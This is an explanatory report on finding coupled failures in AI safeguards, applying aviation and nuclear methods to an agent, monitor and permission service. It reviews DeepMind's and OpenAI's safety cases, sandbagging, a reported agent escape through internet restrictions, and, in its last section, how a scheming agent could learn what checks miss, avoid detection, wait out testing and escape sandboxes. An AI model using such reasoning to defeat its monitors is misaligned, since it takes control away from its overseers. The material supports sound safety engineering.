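Aircraft engineers search for couplings because their safety targets are so strict that even a rare coupling can cause a design to miss them. The usual limit for a catastrophic failure is 1 in a billion per flight hour. Suppose two control channels each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is within the limit. But if 1 in 1,000 of a channel's failures also disables the other, the chance rises to about 1 in 100 million, ten times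 the limit.

ARP4761A, a set of guidelines that the standards body SAE International issued in December 2023, covers three searches under the heading of common cause analysis:

- Zonal safety analysis goes through the aircraft compartment by compartment. It looks for hazards that could affect everything in one place, such as a burst fluid line or a loss of cooling air.
- Particular risks analysis starts from an event outside the systems under study, such as a bird strike or a bursting engine turbine, and asks what it would damage.
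- Common mode analysis examines redundant components for a flaw they share, such as a software error or a resistor from a bad batch.

The searches overlap on purpose. Engineers could find two control cables in one duct during a zonal analysis, then find them again during a particular risks analysis by tracing the path of engine fragments. They start this work alongside the design and repeat it as the design gets more detailed. They can then turn their findings into separation requirements, which are much cheaper to meet before anyone builds the aircraft.

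All three analyses can be adapted to AI deployments. For a zonal analysis of the database example, an engineer would list everything that runs in one cloud region or under one administrator account. For a particular risks analysis, the engineer might start with an expired security certificate, or a document containing hidden instructions to AI models, and follow its effects through the agent, the monitor and the reviewers. For the common mode analysis, the engineer would look for a base model, software library or written policy that both checks use.

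The last of these is the hardest to transfer. An engineer can trace a bad resistor to a batch number, but there is no equivalent identifier for a weakness shared by two language models. The tests described earlier found substantial overlap even between models from different companies.

### Unsafe actions without a failed part

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control and asks how a command could be unsafe, whether or not anything has failed. For example, a thermostat beside a cold window can overheat a room even though the thermostat, the wiring and the boiler all work, so someone listing broken parts would not find the fault. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment on 27 programs with John Knight, developed STPA at MIT, and it is now in ordinary industrial use. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch,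 Putze and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ISO 21448 standard for road vehicles recommends STPA alongside an adapted form of fault tree analysis.

The analyst begins with the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. In the database example, the loss is the customers' orders, and the hazardous condition is a destructive change running on the live database without valid approval.

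Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of which parts give commands, which parts carry them out, and what information comes back. The agent sends changes to the database, and the monitor and the permission service can allow or block them. All three get some of their information about the database from the record of which databases are live.

The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways it could be unsafe. For the monitor's command to block a change, the results might be:

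| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The monitor approves a deletion because the record lists the live database as a test copy |
| Given when harmful | The monitor blocks the restoration of deleted orders because it looks like a mass change |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The block arrives after the two-second wait, when the change has already run |
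| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The block lapses when the monitor restarts, and the agent's repeated request goes through |

Finally, the analyst asks what could cause each unsafe command, or cause other parts of the system to fail to act on a safe one. The monitor may have approved the deletion because nobody updated the record when the company put the database into service. The late block may come from a slow network, a long queue or a change that takes a long time to read. Asking the same questions about the permission service leads the analyst to the shared login service, because the permission service allows requests when it cannot confirm who sent them.

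Each finding can become a requirement. For the late block, the requirement could be that no change runs until the monitor has approved that exact change. The check then fails closed, whatever caused the delay. This also covers a case that a list of slow components would miss, where the agent edits a change after the monitor approves it but before it runs.

The dependency table and STPA have different blind spots:

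| Coupling | Dependency table | STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Both checks fail open during a login outage | Visible in one row | Found when the analyst asks why each check might allow a change |
| The monitor's verdict arrives too late | Found only if the analyst asks about slow resources | Found through the standard question about timing |
| Approval relies on an outdated record | Found only if someone lists the record | Found when the analyst asks where the monitor gets its information |
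| Agent and monitor misread the same request | Suggested by the shared base model | Easy to miss, because a shared model is neither a command nor a reply |

An analyst with time for only one method should probably choose the table, which is quicker and deals directly with shared resources. STPA is more useful where software acts on delayed or mistaken information, which is common in AI deployments. Its results depend on the diagram. If the analyst leaves out an engineer who can change the permission rules at night, the questions won't cover that engineer's commands.

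### Tests in a running system

Both paper methods depend on what people believe about the system, and a test can show that those beliefs are wrong. The following tests suit the database example and use a copy of the database and planted destructive changes.

| Test | What the engineers do | Coupling it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Give one part a wrong, late or missing answer | An outdated record misleads both checks |
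| Load test | Raise the number of requests, then return it to normal | Late verdicts, or an overload that persists afterwards |
| Loss of a shared service | Switch off the login service | Both checks fail open |
| Recovery drill | Start with the system down and bring it back | Engineers cannot sign in to make repairs |

Before such a test, engineers should write down what they expect to happen and when they will stop the test. If they expect the permission service to block every change during a login outage and it allows one, they know their prediction was wrong. Without a written prediction, they can easily explain the result away. After the test, they need to confirm that both the service and every safeguard are working again, because a repair can restore one without the other.

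Deliberate outages save a lot of time. In the database example, the login service is down 1/1,000 of the time. If the company planted 1,000 destructive changes at random moments, it could expect only about one to fall in an outage, and there is a 37% chance that none would. Switching the service off and trying a single change reveals the coupling at once, because the checks always fail open when they lose the login service. A coupling that appears only some of the time, such as two models misreading the same request, still takes many trials to find.

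Load tests have to account for cluster size, because a small cluster may handle a change that overwhelms a large one. To reproduce the 2024 failure involving OpenAI's telemetry service, a test would have needed a cluster as large as the biggest ones in the live service, or enough simulated requests to imitate one. It would also have had to run until the cached addresses expired.

A smaller test could still have given a warning if the engineers had measured the load on the control plane. If that load grew with the square of the number of machines, it would have quadrupled between a cluster of 100 and one of 200, and again between 200 and 400. That trend would have been a good reason to stop the rollout, though it would not have shown exactly where a control plane would break or what would stop working when it did.

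Recovery drills measure how long a repair takes, which analysts often just assume. A realistic drill starts from the state a failure would leave behind, with full queues and expired caches, and withholds the tools that the failure would disable. If engineers normally repair the login service by signing in through it, the drill should make them find another way. AWS discovered during the outage that it had no recovery procedure for its lease manager, a gap that a drill could have revealed earlier.

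Pan and colleagues describe other ways to produce failures faster, drawn from industrial reliability testing. Engineers can run an AI system more heavily than usual, give it difficult or corrupted inputs, or place it in a harsher environment. These tests are good for finding couplings but poor for estimating how often they occur. A monitor that fails 50 times at ten times its normal load won't necessarily fail five times at normal load, because overload may not occur at all below some limit.

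Fault injection finds only the problems caused by the faults engineers inject. If 20 shared services could each be missing, slow or wrong, there are 60 single faults to try and 1,710 pairs of faults in different services, before counting different loads or orders of events. Few companies would run them all, so the paper methods are useful for choosing which to try.

Testing the live system also carries some risk, so engineers usually limit the damage by starting with a copy or a small share of users. But a test on 1% of the traffic may never fill a shared queue, so it can miss the coupling they are looking for.

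### Ten teams and one reactor system

A method is more useful when different people who apply it reach similar answers. The European Commission's research centre at Ispra, Italy, ran a series of exercises to investigate this, and the second covered common-cause failure. *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987) lists that exercise's aims as assessing the state of the art, measuring the uncertainties and eventually agreeing on common procedures.

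Ten teams from eight countries took part in 1984 and 1985, all analysing the emergency feedwater system of the Grohnde reactor in West Germany. The organisers fixed the system's boundaries, the definition of success and the treatment of independent failures, but let each team choose its own methods and data for common-cause failures. Each team also separately interpreted the same set of event reports from US plants, which showed whether their interpretations agreed.

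The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's account of the exercise explains where the teams' answers diverged but doesn't give their final figures or the gap between the highest and lowest. Most of the differences that came from the analysts arose before any calculation, when they decided which couplings to consider. Once the teams had the same fault tree and interpreted the data the same way, the choice between established models, such as the beta factor and its relatives, made little difference. The greatest uncertainties came from collecting and interpreting the data.

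Two analysts can apply the same formula to the same failure records and get very different estimates if they classify partial failures differently. Suppose that in 95 events one pump failed alone, in 1 event both pumps failed, and in 4 events one pump failed while its partner was badly worn but still running. An analyst who counts only complete failures concludes that 1% of events disable both pumps. An analyst who also counts the worn pumps as failures gets 5%.

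A participant's report, *Benchmark exercise of the European Community on common cause failure* (1986), warns that two kinds of mistake can lead to extremely pessimistic results when analysts apply data from one system to another with a different number of redundant parts. For example, suppose a shared cause disables two of the four pumps at one plant, and an analyst applies this event to a plant with two pumps. Four pumps form six possible pairs, so if the cause was equally likely to disable any pair, the event should count as one sixth of a double failure. An analyst who counts it as a whole double failure gives it six times the weight it should have.

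Later exercises had mixed results. SKI's *Nordic/German Working Group on Common cause Failure analysis*, a report from the Swedish nuclear regulator, again found that data interpretation had an important effect on the result. In a Nordic study that drew on experience from the earlier exercises, different groups' best estimates for one accident sequence generally agreed well. Shared procedures may therefore make answers more consistent, but teams that agree closely could still all have missed the same coupling.

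The benchmark was also only partly a test of the US procedures. One of the ten teams used an early draft of them, which their authors then revised using what they had learned, so the benchmark doesn't provide an independent trial of the finished version. For AI developers, the most useful result is where the differences arose. Listing what a company's checks share probably deserves more time than choosing between beta and alpha factors.

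### Comparisons of STPA with fault trees

Researchers have also applied STPA and fault trees to the same systems. STPA's supporters say that in these comparisons it finds the causes fault trees find and many others, mostly involving software, timing and parts that work as designed. This is plausible, because STPA includes a standard question about timing, which ordinary fault trees lack. The comparisons are weaker evidence that STPA makes systems safer.

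Counting findings can mislead. One analyst may write "the verdict arrives late" as a single entry, while another lists a slow network, a long queue and a long document separately. Findings also differ in importance. In the database example, the login outage accounts for ten of every eleven destructive changes, so a method that finds the outage is more useful than one that misses it but finds thirty minor problems. Analysts who favour a method may also be generous about borderline cases if they decide which of its findings are valid.

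Nobody has a complete list of the true hazards, so a study comparing two methods can show that one found hazards the other missed, but not how many both missed.

Two teams' findings offer a way to estimate this. Suppose one team finds 20 hazards, another finds 15, and 11 appear on both lists. If the teams search independently, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 11 ≈ 27

The two lists contain 24 different hazards, so about 3 would seem to be missing. But the formula assumes that the two searches are independent, and the objection to assuming this for monitors also applies to searches, because some hazards are hard for everyone to find. For example, there could be 60 hazards, 10 of them so obvious that both teams find them. If the first team finds 10 of the 50 obscure hazards and the second finds 5, with one in common, the teams would produce the same lists, but 36 hazards would be missing instead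 of 3.

In a fairer trial, the organizers would plant couplings in a test deployment and have teams look for them without being told what they were. Even if a team found 8 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate would run from about 44% to 97%. The trial would also cover only the kinds of coupling the organizers had thought of.

The evidence on AI is even thinner. In 2025 Mylius used STPA to analyse a published safety argument for a frontier AI system, and reported that it could identify causes that less structured methods might miss. He analysed a written scenario instead of a working deployment, so he could not determine which of the causes would lead to harm in practice, or how often.

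STPA does not provide probabilities, and similar-looking findings can differ greatly in importance. In the database example, suppose that 2 verdicts in 1,000 arrive too late. If this affects only the monitor, the risk rises from 0.10 to 0.12 destructive changes per million tasks. If the same network delay also makes the permission service fail open, the risk rises to about 2.1. An analyst who finds a problem with STPA therefore still needs a fault tree, or another way to calculate the risk, to decide how urgently to fix it.

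### What causal Bayesian networks add

A fault tree usually treats each event as having either happened or not, but many couplings only change how likely an event is. Heavy traffic, for example, makes it more likely that a parked van will hide a pedestrian from a camera. A Bayesian network represents such links as arrows between factors, with a table giving the probability of each outcome under each set of conditions. In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow runs from a cause to its effect, so the analyst can also calculate the effect of changing part of the system.

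Gansch and colleagues show the difference with a camera that detects objects in different weather. Their illustrative probabilities give the following results.

| Situation | Objects missed |
|---|---|
| All scenes as they occur | 5.5% |
| Scenes that happen to be bright | 4.8% |
| Every scene made bright | 5.9% |
| Every scene made moderately bright | 5.1% |

In Gansch and colleagues' example, the camera misses fewer objects in bright scenes because those scenes are usually sunny, and objects are easier to detect in the sun than in rain or snow. Brightness itself makes detection slightly worse. An engineer who relied on the correlation and brightened the pictures would raise the share of missed objects from 5.5% to 5.66%, while one who used the causal calculation and aimed for moderate brightness would lower it to 5.39%.

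The same distinction matters for a company studying its monitor's mistakes. In the database example, suppose the record of live databases is outdated for 0.5% of the destructive changes that the agent proposes. When the record is outdated, the monitor and the permission service each miss 90% of the changes. When the record is correct, each misses 0.55%, independently of the other. Each check still fails about 1 time in 100 overall.

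| Arrangement | Destructive changes per million tasks |
|---|---|
| As it stands | 4.1 |
| Monitor makes half as many mistakes when the record is correct | 4.1 |
| Record always correct | 0.03 |
| Monitor switched off | 10 |

The company's logs would show that the permission service also failed on 41% of the changes that the monitor missed. Both tend to fail when the record is wrong, but the monitor's mistakes don't cause the permission service to fail. Switching off the monitor would therefore leave the permission service's failure rate at about 1%. Using 41% as the failure rate without the monitor would wrongly predict 410 destructive changes per million tasks. Keeping the record up to date is the most effective improvement, and a better monitor would hardly help.

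An analyst could get the same figures from a fault tree that included the outdated record. But the network handles partial influences more naturally and makes it harder to confuse a correlation with an effect.

Gansch and colleagues also compare the two methods on a vehicle with two redundant sensors. Their fault tree treats traffic density and blocked views as independent. In the network, heavy traffic affects one sensor directly and the other by blocking its view. The network can separate these routes, so an engineer can see which sensor to improve first. About 82% of heavy traffic's effect on missed objects comes through the direct route.

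Some of the differences in Gansch and colleagues' comparison have less to do with coupling. Removing heavy traffic eliminates the risk in the fault tree but reduces it by a factor of about 3.6 in the network, largely because the network includes the chance that sensors miss objects in good conditions too. An analyst could have added that chance to the tree as well. The figures in the example don't come from a real perception system, and they say the approach still needs validation with real data.

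A network also needs much more information than a simple tree. A factor with three values that depends on three others, each also with three values, requires probabilities for 27 combinations of their values. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw the arrows but to estimate the probabilities from data, because people's numerical guesses are prone to bias. An expert who doesn't know that both checks use one record will leave out the arrows from it. And since the arrows can't form a loop, a basic causal network has the same trouble with feedback as a fault tree.

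## What published AI safety cases and risk models leave out

An outsider checking an AI deployment for missing couplings has to start from what the developer publishes, which seldom includes a fault tree. There seems to be no published count of AI safety cases that contain a fault tree or a quantified probabilistic risk assessment. Such analyses are common in the car industry, but developers of general-purpose models mostly argue in prose.

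### Cars and general-purpose models

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that developers of automated vehicles already use safety cases. These developers can borrow the car industry's methods for the underlying analysis. ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, divides dependent failures into common-cause and cascading failures, and engineers are expected to look for both. They may also split one strict requirement between two redundant parts and hold each to a lower standard, but only after showing that the parts are sufficiently independent. An AI developer who writes that a filter and a reviewer back each other up is doing much the same thing without having to show that the two are independent. However, following ISO 26262 doesn't guarantee that an analyst will look beyond the vehicle, for example at the remote staff that Waymo's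 cars shared.

For general-purpose models, most of the published material is still preparatory. In 2024 Anthropic wrote about a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, but called the results sketches because a full safety case would need far more detailed quantitative assessments. Two years later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

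### A sketch with a numerical target

Buhl and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, were among the first to set out what an AI safety case would contain: objectives, arguments, evidence, and the scope within which the argument holds. Their illustrative case is for a model that anyone with a free account can use. The risk is unacceptable if the model has at least a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe even if it tries. Buhl and colleagues do not claim this argument would be enough for any real system.

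Developers of more dangerous models are expected to base their safety cases on safeguards, and the strict target for catastrophic risk leaves very little room for those safeguards to fail together. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone seriously attempts to cause a catastrophe with the model once every 2,000 years on average, and that two checks each miss 1 attempt in 100.

| Beta factor for the two checks | Chance of a catastrophe per year | Compared with the limit |
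|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1 in 20 million | Half |
| 0.01 | 1 in 10 million | About the same |
| 0.1 | 1 in 1.9 million | More than five times |

The developer would need to show that no more than about 1% of one check's failures also disable the other. The figure for motor-driven pumps in the nuclear industry is 1.1%, slightly above that limit.

The illustrative case also includes an AI assistant that watches for violations of the usage policy and flags them to a member of staff. These look like two checks, but if the employee sees only what the assistant flags, both have to work for the company to catch a violation. They belong under an OR gate. If each misses 1 violation in 100, together they miss

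1 − 0.99² = 0.0199

or about 2%, which is almost 200 times the 0.01% that a reader would get by multiplying the two rates. This does little damage to the illustrative case, which rests mainly on what the model cannot do. But a list of safeguards in prose doesn't tell a reader which gate connects them, and anyone drawing even a rough tree would have to decide.

Researchers at the University of York took a broader approach in 2025 with the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. They start from the whole system in its setting, so the safety case covers tools, staff and shared services as well as the model. A general template like this can't identify the couplings in a particular deployment, but a developer who follows it has to describe the parts that could be coupled.

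### The outside review of DeepMind's case

Google DeepMind argues in a published safety case that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months examining that safety case. They tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's bias towards finding it safe.

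DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that tests suggest Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't have both. In a fault tree, stealth and awareness would be two inputs to an AND gate, so DeepMind needs to rule out only one of them.

The two inputs are separate abilities, but the evidence about them can fail together. A model that deliberately did badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging, could appear to lack both. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stealth tests are wrong and a 10% chance that the awareness tests are wrong. If the errors are independent, there is a 1% chance that both sets of tests are wrong. Add a 5% chance that the model was sandbagging throughout, and the figure rises to

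0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

or about 6%. The reviewers object that DeepMind has not proved the absence of sandbagging, and that the stealth tests are less independent than their number suggests. A model would probably need some awareness of its situation to sandbag, so this error is most likely with the very models that the tests are supposed to catch.

Barrett and colleagues also question whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Each change went through a privileged channel without anyone needing to hide it, and the ordinary controls failed to stop it. A fault tree for severe harm would therefore need another branch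 for cases that combine privileged access and failed controls without stealth.

These examples are weaker evidence than they look. The reviewers define severe harm as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the financial threshold. The CrowdStrike outage caused losses well above it, estimated at $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Both were accidents, and the reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind meant its case to cover mistakes. The CrowdStrike outage is good evidence against DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, but weaker evidence about a scheming model, which would have to deliberately get a harmful change accepted.

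A more basic problem is that the reviewers had no model of the system. They did not know whether "the AI model" included its tools, long-term memory and guardrails, or which of Google's roughly 185,000 employees "internal deployment" covered. Without a list of the parts, an analyst looking for couplings cannot fill in a table of parts and the resources they share.

The reviewers would normally expect an analysis of possible faults and a quantitative estimate of the failures that remain. DeepMind published neither with its paper. It may have done both internally, and the reviewers say only that they had no access to such work. They also couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a deployment decision or had written it purely as research. It is therefore fair to criticize DeepMind for publishing too little for a reader to check the couplings between failures, but not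 for drawing a fault tree that omits them.

DeepMind compares oversight of its model to oversight of employees, which has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company. Barrett and colleagues reply that AI systems work faster and at a larger scale, are more likely to fail in the same way as one another, and may produce more output than people can review. Human reviewers also get tired of alerts and come to trust the machine. If many copies of one model make the same mistake on the same day, they could overwhelm a review team much as the power cut overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff.

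The reviewers also describe a cascade that could last for months. A model in use today might weaken the company's safeguards, deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model could then exploit the weakness. For example, the first model might write part of the software that monitors the second. Tests of the first model alone would not detect this, and a miss rate measured before the monitoring software changed would no longer apply. The safety case for the second model would need to include what the first had been allowed to change.

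Barrett and colleagues regard these gaps as typical of the field. They praise DeepMind for publishing its tests and identifying several weaknesses in its own argument, disclosures that made their critique possible. They recommend that developers who must keep evidence confidential at least disclose that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and let trusted reviewers see it where possible.

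### OpenAI's safeguards in 2026

OpenAI has written about couplings more directly than most developers, probably because a shared package service had just helped its agents reach the internet. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes monitoring, alignment and security as safeguards that reinforce one another. The company's September guidelines on safety cases cover only reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The blogger thezvi lists more of the guidelines' contents in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) covers both training and deployment.

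| Problem | What OpenAI does or recommends | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resources | Remove potentially vulnerable shared services, and attack every service a model could touch to look for gaps | OpenAI in August, The Indian Express |
| Joint failure | Design network controls so that one compromise is not enough, and judge whether the combined protections suffice | OpenAI in August, OpenAI in November |
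| Overload | Pause the activity if staff cannot dismiss a critical alert within 30 minutes | OpenAI in August |
| Recovery | Check each workload before it resumes, and keep the ability to roll back | OpenAI in August, thezvi |

The rule about a single compromise can be written as a requirement on a fault tree whose top event is "an agent reaches the internet without permission". No minimal cut set may consist of only one compromised workload or supporting service. The rule does not limit the probability that two barriers both fail. If both contain the same software flaw, an agent that finds it in one can use it on the other.

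Complete separation is also hard to achieve. According to a report that thezvi quotes, an agent slipped through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions in September and queried a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models. By November OpenAI was having teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems. One goal is to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from, which directly tests for a coupling that contributed to the July incident.

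The monitoring system's detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which are there mainly to remove false alarms. This staging saves computing power, though monitoring still uses about 20% as much as the work it monitors. But the investigators can only catch what the detectors pass on. If the detectors miss 5% of real problems and the investigators wrongly dismiss 5% of the rest, the system misses 9.75%. Treating the stages as independent backups would give a incorrect estimate of 0.25%.

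OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions in that hour. The rule fails closed if staff are too busy to reach a conclusion, which is a sensible defence against overload, but a message must still reach someone who can pause the run. The September guidelines recommend an alert system that can pause it automatically.

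Safeguards can also depend on the same kind of model, which is a less obvious shared resource. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If a similar model also helps with monitoring and with checking training data, one weakness could affect all three safeguards. This is a reasonable concern because researchers have measured overlap between models' errors, but they measured it on test questions, and finding a security hole may be very different.

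thezvi considers OpenAI's September guidelines a good list but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about the habit of enumerating risks, which is the same weakness that reviewers of the Reactor Safety Study saw in any claim to completeness. He would also like OpenAI to count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it. Those records would also help the company to estimate a beta factor.

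Outsiders cannot calculate a joint failure rate for OpenAI's safeguards from any of these posts. The company may have better internal estimates, and it has security reasons not to publish which combinations of failures would let a model escape.

### Proposals for a fuller risk model

Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) for AI in April 2025. The assessor starts from features of the system, such as its capabilities, knowledge and tools, and traces how each could lead to harm in society. Because failure rates are seldom available, the assessor sorts likelihood and severity into bands, records the assumptions behind each estimate, and combines the results in a report card.

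Bands represent uncertainty about each safeguard's failure rate better than a single precise number, but they don't cover uncertainty about whether the safeguards fail together. Suppose one route to harm requires three safeguards to fail, and the assessor puts each failure rate between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Multiplying the bands gives a range of 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000. If one cause accounts for all the failures, the true range is still 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, which doesn't overlap with the calculated one. Adding up the probabilities of separate routes to harm is safer, because ignoring overlap between routes cannot make the total too low, although missing a route can.

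In 2025, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long worked on the assurance of critical software, worried that AI developers draw the system boundary too narrowly and underestimate how much more confidence a critical system needs than an everyday one. Since nobody understands a large model well enough to vouch for its behaviour, they prefer to surround it with simpler guards that engineers can check thoroughly. They acknowledge that this is difficult when a guard itself needs AI, for instance to recognise other vehicles on the road. In the database example, the permission service could be a simple guard, provided that someone also maintains the record of live databases it relies on.

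In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) see significant limitations in alignment researchers' work on safety cases. Their case study combines the danger that a model might deceive its developers with the danger of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An analyst who drew a separate fault tree for each danger could miss that a deceptive model might hide what it knows about weapons when its developers test it.

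Several of these critics have worked together or on the same ideas. Bloomfield and the other reviewers of DeepMind's case used a method that he and Rushby developed. Ibrahim Habli worked on the BIG argument, on "Clear, Compelling Arguments", and on the paper in which McDermid and colleagues doubted whether one AI could vouch for another. Their criticisms may well be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected people would be, for the same reason that two monitors built on the same base model are less reassuring than two unrelated ones.

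### Seven alignment techniques and seven ways to fail

Developers often rely on defence in depth, using several safeguards against the same harm in case one fails. In 2025 Leonard Dung and Florian Mai asked how well this works for alignment techniques, the methods developers use to make models behave as intended. They compared seven techniques with seven failure modes, conditions under which a technique might not keep a model safe. They found that three widely used techniques share nearly all of their failure modes.

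A simple model shows how much that matters. Suppose a technique has six failure modes, each with an independent 10% chance of being present, and any one of them defeats it. The technique then fails with probability

1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.47

| Techniques in use | Chance that all of them fail |
|---|---|
| One technique with six failure modes | 47% |
| Three techniques that share the same six | 47% |
| Three techniques with six separate failure modes each | 10% |
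| The first technique and another with only two of the same six | 19% |

The last row shows that a second technique can be useful even if all its weaknesses overlap with the first one's. Its usefulness depends on how many of the first technique's failure modes it can survive. A developer who already uses two of the three similar techniques would gain much less from the third than from a technique with different weaknesses, unless the dissimilar one has serious faults of its own.

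The ratings are Dung and Mai's judgement, not measurements of trained models. Their table and text are also inconsistent about iterated amplification, a technique in which a person answers hard questions with help from copies of a model, and a new model learns from the results. Anyone using the table to choose a combination of techniques should check that entry against the text.

A table of yes-or-no ratings also gives every failure mode equal weight. If one mode has a 50% chance of being present and the other six have a 1% chance each, a technique that survives only the first is more valuable than one that survives the other six. The analysis is most useful as a list of questions for a developer who counts several alignment techniques as separate layers of protection. It cannot supply the probabilities for a fault tree, and it covers only how developers train a model, so it leaves out failures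 such as a login outage or an overloaded monitor.

### An agent that works against its safeguards

A beta factor estimated from past failures describes machines that do not choose when they fail. A capable agent trying to get past its safeguards could look for occasions when all of them would fail, so safeguards that had always failed separately might start to fail together. This is a serious objection to estimating the risk from past correlations. Anthropic's sketches already assume that the developer cannot rule out a model that could sandbag its tests and undermine monitoring.

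In the database example, a monitor and a permission service each miss 1 destructive change in 100, independently. An agent that proposes destructive changes by accident gets 1 in 10,000 of them past both. An agent that is trying to delete the orders and knows exactly what each check misses can choose a change that both miss and succeed every time, even though the checks' misses are still uncorrelated across ordinary changes.

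Partial knowledge of the checks also helps the agent. Suppose the company shuts the agent down the first time either check catches it. An agent that guesses blindly has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. If it can recognise and avoid 99% of the changes that the checks would catch, it is left choosing between about 100 of those 9,999 changes and the one that would get through. Its chance rises to about 1 in 101, although neither check has become less reliable. Without the shutdown, an agent guessing blindly would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 10,000 attempts, so the risk also depends on how the company responds when it catches an attempt.

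Testing offers limited reassurance because the agent may behave differently when it recognises a test. In its September guidelines, OpenAI tells developers to track whether models do this. A company could plant 1,000 destructive changes and find no joint failures, yet learn little about an agent that was deliberately waiting until testing ended.

The objection applies more to the tree's probabilities than to its structure. If the monitor and the permission service both accept orders from one administrator account, an agent that takes over that account defeats both checks, whether it attacks deliberately or stumbles on the password. If each check has its own account, the agent has to take over both, and each attempt is another chance to catch it. If each takeover has a 30% chance of succeeding unnoticed, separate accounts reduce the chance of defeating both checks from 30% to 9%, provided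 that the accounts don't share a weakness. If both accounts have the same password, the chance stays at 30%.

Splitting up a service shared by several sandboxes can make agents less likely to escape from all of them but more likely to escape from at least one. Suppose three sandboxes rely on one service that agents have a 30% chance of breaking through. If each sandbox instead has its own service, with an independent 30% chance of failing, the chance that agents escape from all three falls from 30% to 2.7%, but the chance that they escape from at least one rises from 30% to about 66%. The split is a clear improvement if the top event is a coordinated escape, but may be a mistake if one escaped agent can do all the harm. The company could avoid the added risk by making each new service harder to break through, or by putting a second barrier behind all three.

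An analyst can also allow for a hostile agent by assigning a probability of 1 to every failure the agent could cause. In the database example, suppose the agent can reliably mislead the monitor and edit the record of which databases are live. The monitor and the permission service then both fail, and nothing in the tree stops the deletion. If only staff can edit the record, the permission service still has a 1 in 100 chance of failure, at least against an agent that doesn't know which changes the service misses. Preventing the agent from editing the record would therefore reduce its chance of success on a single attempt from 100% to 1%, without any improvement to the monitor.
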